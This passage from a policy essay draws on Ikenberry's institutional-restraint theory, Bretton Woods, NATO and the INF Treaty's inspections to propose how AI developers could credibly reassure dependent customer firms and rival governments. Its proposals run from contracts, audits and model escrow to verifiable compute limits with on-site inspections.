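Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power of states, doubt that membership of these institutions restrained the United States. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praises Ikenberry's work on how victors use restraint but is sceptical of his idea of binding institutions. Realists worry that a powerful state will keep its commitments when little is at stake and break them when the stakes are high, which is when weaker states most need protection.

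When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, the United States helped force their withdrawal by holding up IMF support for the pound. By 1971, foreign governments held far more dollars than the United States could exchange for gold. On 15 August, President Nixon stopped the exchange and put a 10% surcharge on many imports without consulting US allies.

Ikenberry's claim is more modest than this criticism suggests. He acknowledges that the United States tried to lock other states into the institutions while leaving itself as free as possible, and says only that the institutions set some limits on it. The rest of 1971 fits that claim. The United States stayed in the IMF, negotiated new exchange rates with its allies by December and dropped the surcharge. The institutions didn't stop Nixon from breaking the promise, but they gave the allies somewhere to negotiate afterwards. A dependent firm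 might find that useful, but a rival state that feared a single devastating attack would not.

The other main objection is that the allies cooperated because they shared an enemy. Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War makes the effect of the institutions hard to judge before 1989. One reply is that part of the order predates the Cold War. Roland (2003) notes in a review of the book that Ikenberry sees two American orders after 1945. The United States wanted an open world economy to prevent a return to the hostile trading blocs of the 1930s, and it later built alliances to contain the Soviet Union. The timing supports Ikenberry on Bretton Woods, which took place while the Soviet Union was still an ally, but supports him less on NATO, which was one of the later alliances.

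Another reply is that the American alliances outlasted the Soviet Union. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, argues that they did so, contrary to realist expectations, partly because of American restraint and binding institutions. But the allies may have stayed because American power was still useful to them, or because it was too great to oppose. Britain and France had wanted American troops in Europe after the Second World War because they doubted that a purely European institution could restrain Germany. We therefore can't tell from NATO's survival how much was due to its rules and how much to American power.

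Ikenberry (2019) revisited his argument in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. Trump's hostility is an example of type shift. The openness that lets allies influence American policy also lets American voters choose a president who dislikes the institutions.

A rival state should be especially careful with this precedent because the Soviet Union was outside the Western order. Ikenberry thinks the order did reassure Soviet leaders at the end of the Cold War, and that they accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to take advantage of them. But this came after more than 40 years of rivalry. Arms control is a closer precedent because enemies agreed to limits and inspections directly with each other.

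### The missile treaty of 1987

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The treaty combined this limit with unusually intrusive inspections. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to 10 a year by the end. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like one in a banned missile. American inspectors checked the containers leaving the factory but did not tour it. This let them verify the limit while learning relatively little else, and a developer would want the same from an inspector.

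The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. The United States later said that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. It accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. The United States gave six months' notice and left the treaty in August 2019.

Inspections might have missed the new missile even if they had continued, because they covered only sites that the two sides had declared. American intelligence apparently found it anyway, and the United States believed that Russia was in breach. But no inspectors could settle the dispute, and no penalty short of leaving the treaty made Russia comply. Parties to an AI agreement should therefore keep inspections going for as long as the limit lasts and decide in advance who will judge an accusation.

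### What carries over to a company

Customers can sue a developer that breaks its contract, a remedy that France and America's other allies lacked when Nixon stopped exchanging their dollars for gold. For ordinary commercial stakes, a good contract may therefore bind a developer better than Bretton Woods bound the United States.

America's treaties remained in force when a new president took office, but a developer's promise could lose its effect if the company is sold, if it sells its models to a firm that has promised nothing, or if its key staff leave for such a firm, as Windsurf's chief executive left for Google. The promise should therefore forbid the developer to transfer a model unless the recipient accepts the same duties.

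No one could order the United States to leave NATO, but a developer's home government can take control of much of what the developer does. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the US president can require companies to fill certain government orders before others.

A developer's customers usually have no say in what it does, whereas even NATO's smallest member can block a decision because the alliance acts by consensus. A developer could create a customer council with a veto over a narrow question, such as whether to retire a model early, and write that veto into the customers' contracts. The council should not discuss prices, because many of its members would be competitors.

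The developer's motives may also differ. The United States needed its allies' territory and troops, but a large developer can easily do without one small customer. Ikenberry's bargain also appeals most to a leader that wants to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting arrangement. A developer that expects AI to keep widening its lead has less reason to accept limits, so outsiders should ask for them early.

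### Comparing openness with mutual restraint

In the table, openness includes letting outsiders comment on the developer's plans, and mutual restraint includes a customer's promise not to copy the model it buys.

| | Openness | Mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Fear it answers | The developer is hiding something or will act without warning | The developer will use an advantage that everyone can see |
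| Cost in autonomy | Low, unless outsiders also get a veto | High, since each side gives up options it may later want |
| Cost in secrets | Potentially high, because outsiders may need to look widely | Lower if both sides choose a limit that inspectors can check narrowly |
| How fast it can start | Days for a report. Anthropic and METR took about a month from pledge to agreement | Weeks or months for a contract. The INF Treaty took six years of interrupted talks |
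| How easily it is reversed | The developer can stop at any time, but can't take back what it has revealed | It depends on the notice period and the penalty for leaving |
| How it fails | Outsiders learn of a breach but can't stop it, or learn of a lead that frightens them | One side cheats unseen, or leaves when the stakes rise |

Openness is faster than mutual restraint, which is a reason to start with it. The exception is information about a dangerous capability. Proof that a developer is far ahead may frighten a rival if no limit is in place, so the two sides should agree on the limit before the developer reveals the capability.

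### A package for a dependent firm

Suppose a small firm sells software that drafts letters for insurance companies. It runs on one developer's model, for which it pays $500,000 a year, and the developer sells a similar product. Without the model, the firm would lose $1 million a month for the six months it would need to switch. It could take these measures in order:

1. It tests its software on a second supplier's model and keeps the connection ready. This comes first because it needs nobody's consent and also protects the firm against a government order. If it shortens the switch to one month, it cuts the loss from $6 million to $1 million. At a cost of $300,000 a year, it is worth paying for if the chance of a cutoff is above 6% a year.
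2. It signs a two-year contract with 90 days' notice before any cutoff, binding on a new owner. A contract is the quickest restraint to arrange, and courts can enforce it. The usual limit on damages, about a year's fees, would cover only half of a $1 million loss, so the firm should ask for a limit of at least $1 million.
3. The developer promises not to use the firm's data to build its own product, and an auditor chosen by the firm checks who has opened that data. This is where the firm most needs openness, because copying is hard to notice. In return, it promises not to train a model on the developer's outputs and lets the same auditor check.
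4. It joins other customers in asking for a council with a veto over the early retirement of models. One small firm has little influence, but 50 together may matter to the developer. This takes longer because they have to organise first.
5. The same customers ask the developer to place an older model in escrow. This comes last because it exposes the developer to theft, and the customers would need their own computers to run the model.

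The audit in the third step is important because it helps deter copying. Suppose copying would earn the developer $5 million and cost the firm $8 million, which the firm could recover in court. The developer would then expect to gain from copying unless the firm had a better than 62.5% chance of proving it, which is unlikely without an audit. The contract would also have to exempt copying from the limit on damages so that the firm could recover the full $8 million.

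### A package for a rival state

Suppose a government fears that another country will attack its power grid with help from models built by a developer there. The developer could begin by publishing its government contracts, as far as the law allows, and naming an office to report any incident involving its AI agents. It can do this within weeks and without revealing how capable its models are. The main benefit is that the worried government becomes less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

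The next measure is a risky step of the kind Kydd describes. The developer could use its best model to look for flaws in widely used grid software and report them to the software's makers, including those in the rival state. Once the makers fix a flaw, nobody can use it in an attack. Any developer would spend some staff time and computing power on this, but one that plans to help with an attack would also lose a possible way in. The developer might hold back its most valuable discoveries, so the rival should treat the reports as modest evidence of the developer's intentions, though they would still make the rival's grid safer.

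Patell and Guest cite Cebul and colleagues, who found that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. This is a reason to take small steps before negotiating over larger ones. The home government has to join at this point, because the rival mainly fears that government.

The two governments could then promise not to attack each other's power grids or AI projects. Mazarr sees promises of the second kind as a base for further measures, such as working together against terrorists who try to make biological weapons with AI. This cooperation is a good place to start because both governments would want it even if they distrusted each other. Mazarr also suggests that the United States use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that other countries don't conclude that it means to subjugate them.

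Promises alone won't satisfy a government that fears for its survival, so the next measure is a limit that both sides can check. For example, they could agree that no developer in either country will train a model with more than a set amount of computing power until it has passed joint tests. Inspections of the large data centres should begin on the day the limit takes effect. Earlier inspections might reveal a frightening lead before anything restrained it, while a delay would leave each side having to trust the other in the meantime. As at Votkinsk, the inspectors should see only what they need to check the limit.

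Finally, the governments should settle how long the limit and its inspections last, who hears accusations, and what penalty applies short of ending the agreement. They should leave a long commitment until last because it would make an early mistake in the limit hard to correct. None of this physically prevents the home government from taking over the developer and breaking its promise, so the rival should keep strengthening its grid throughout.
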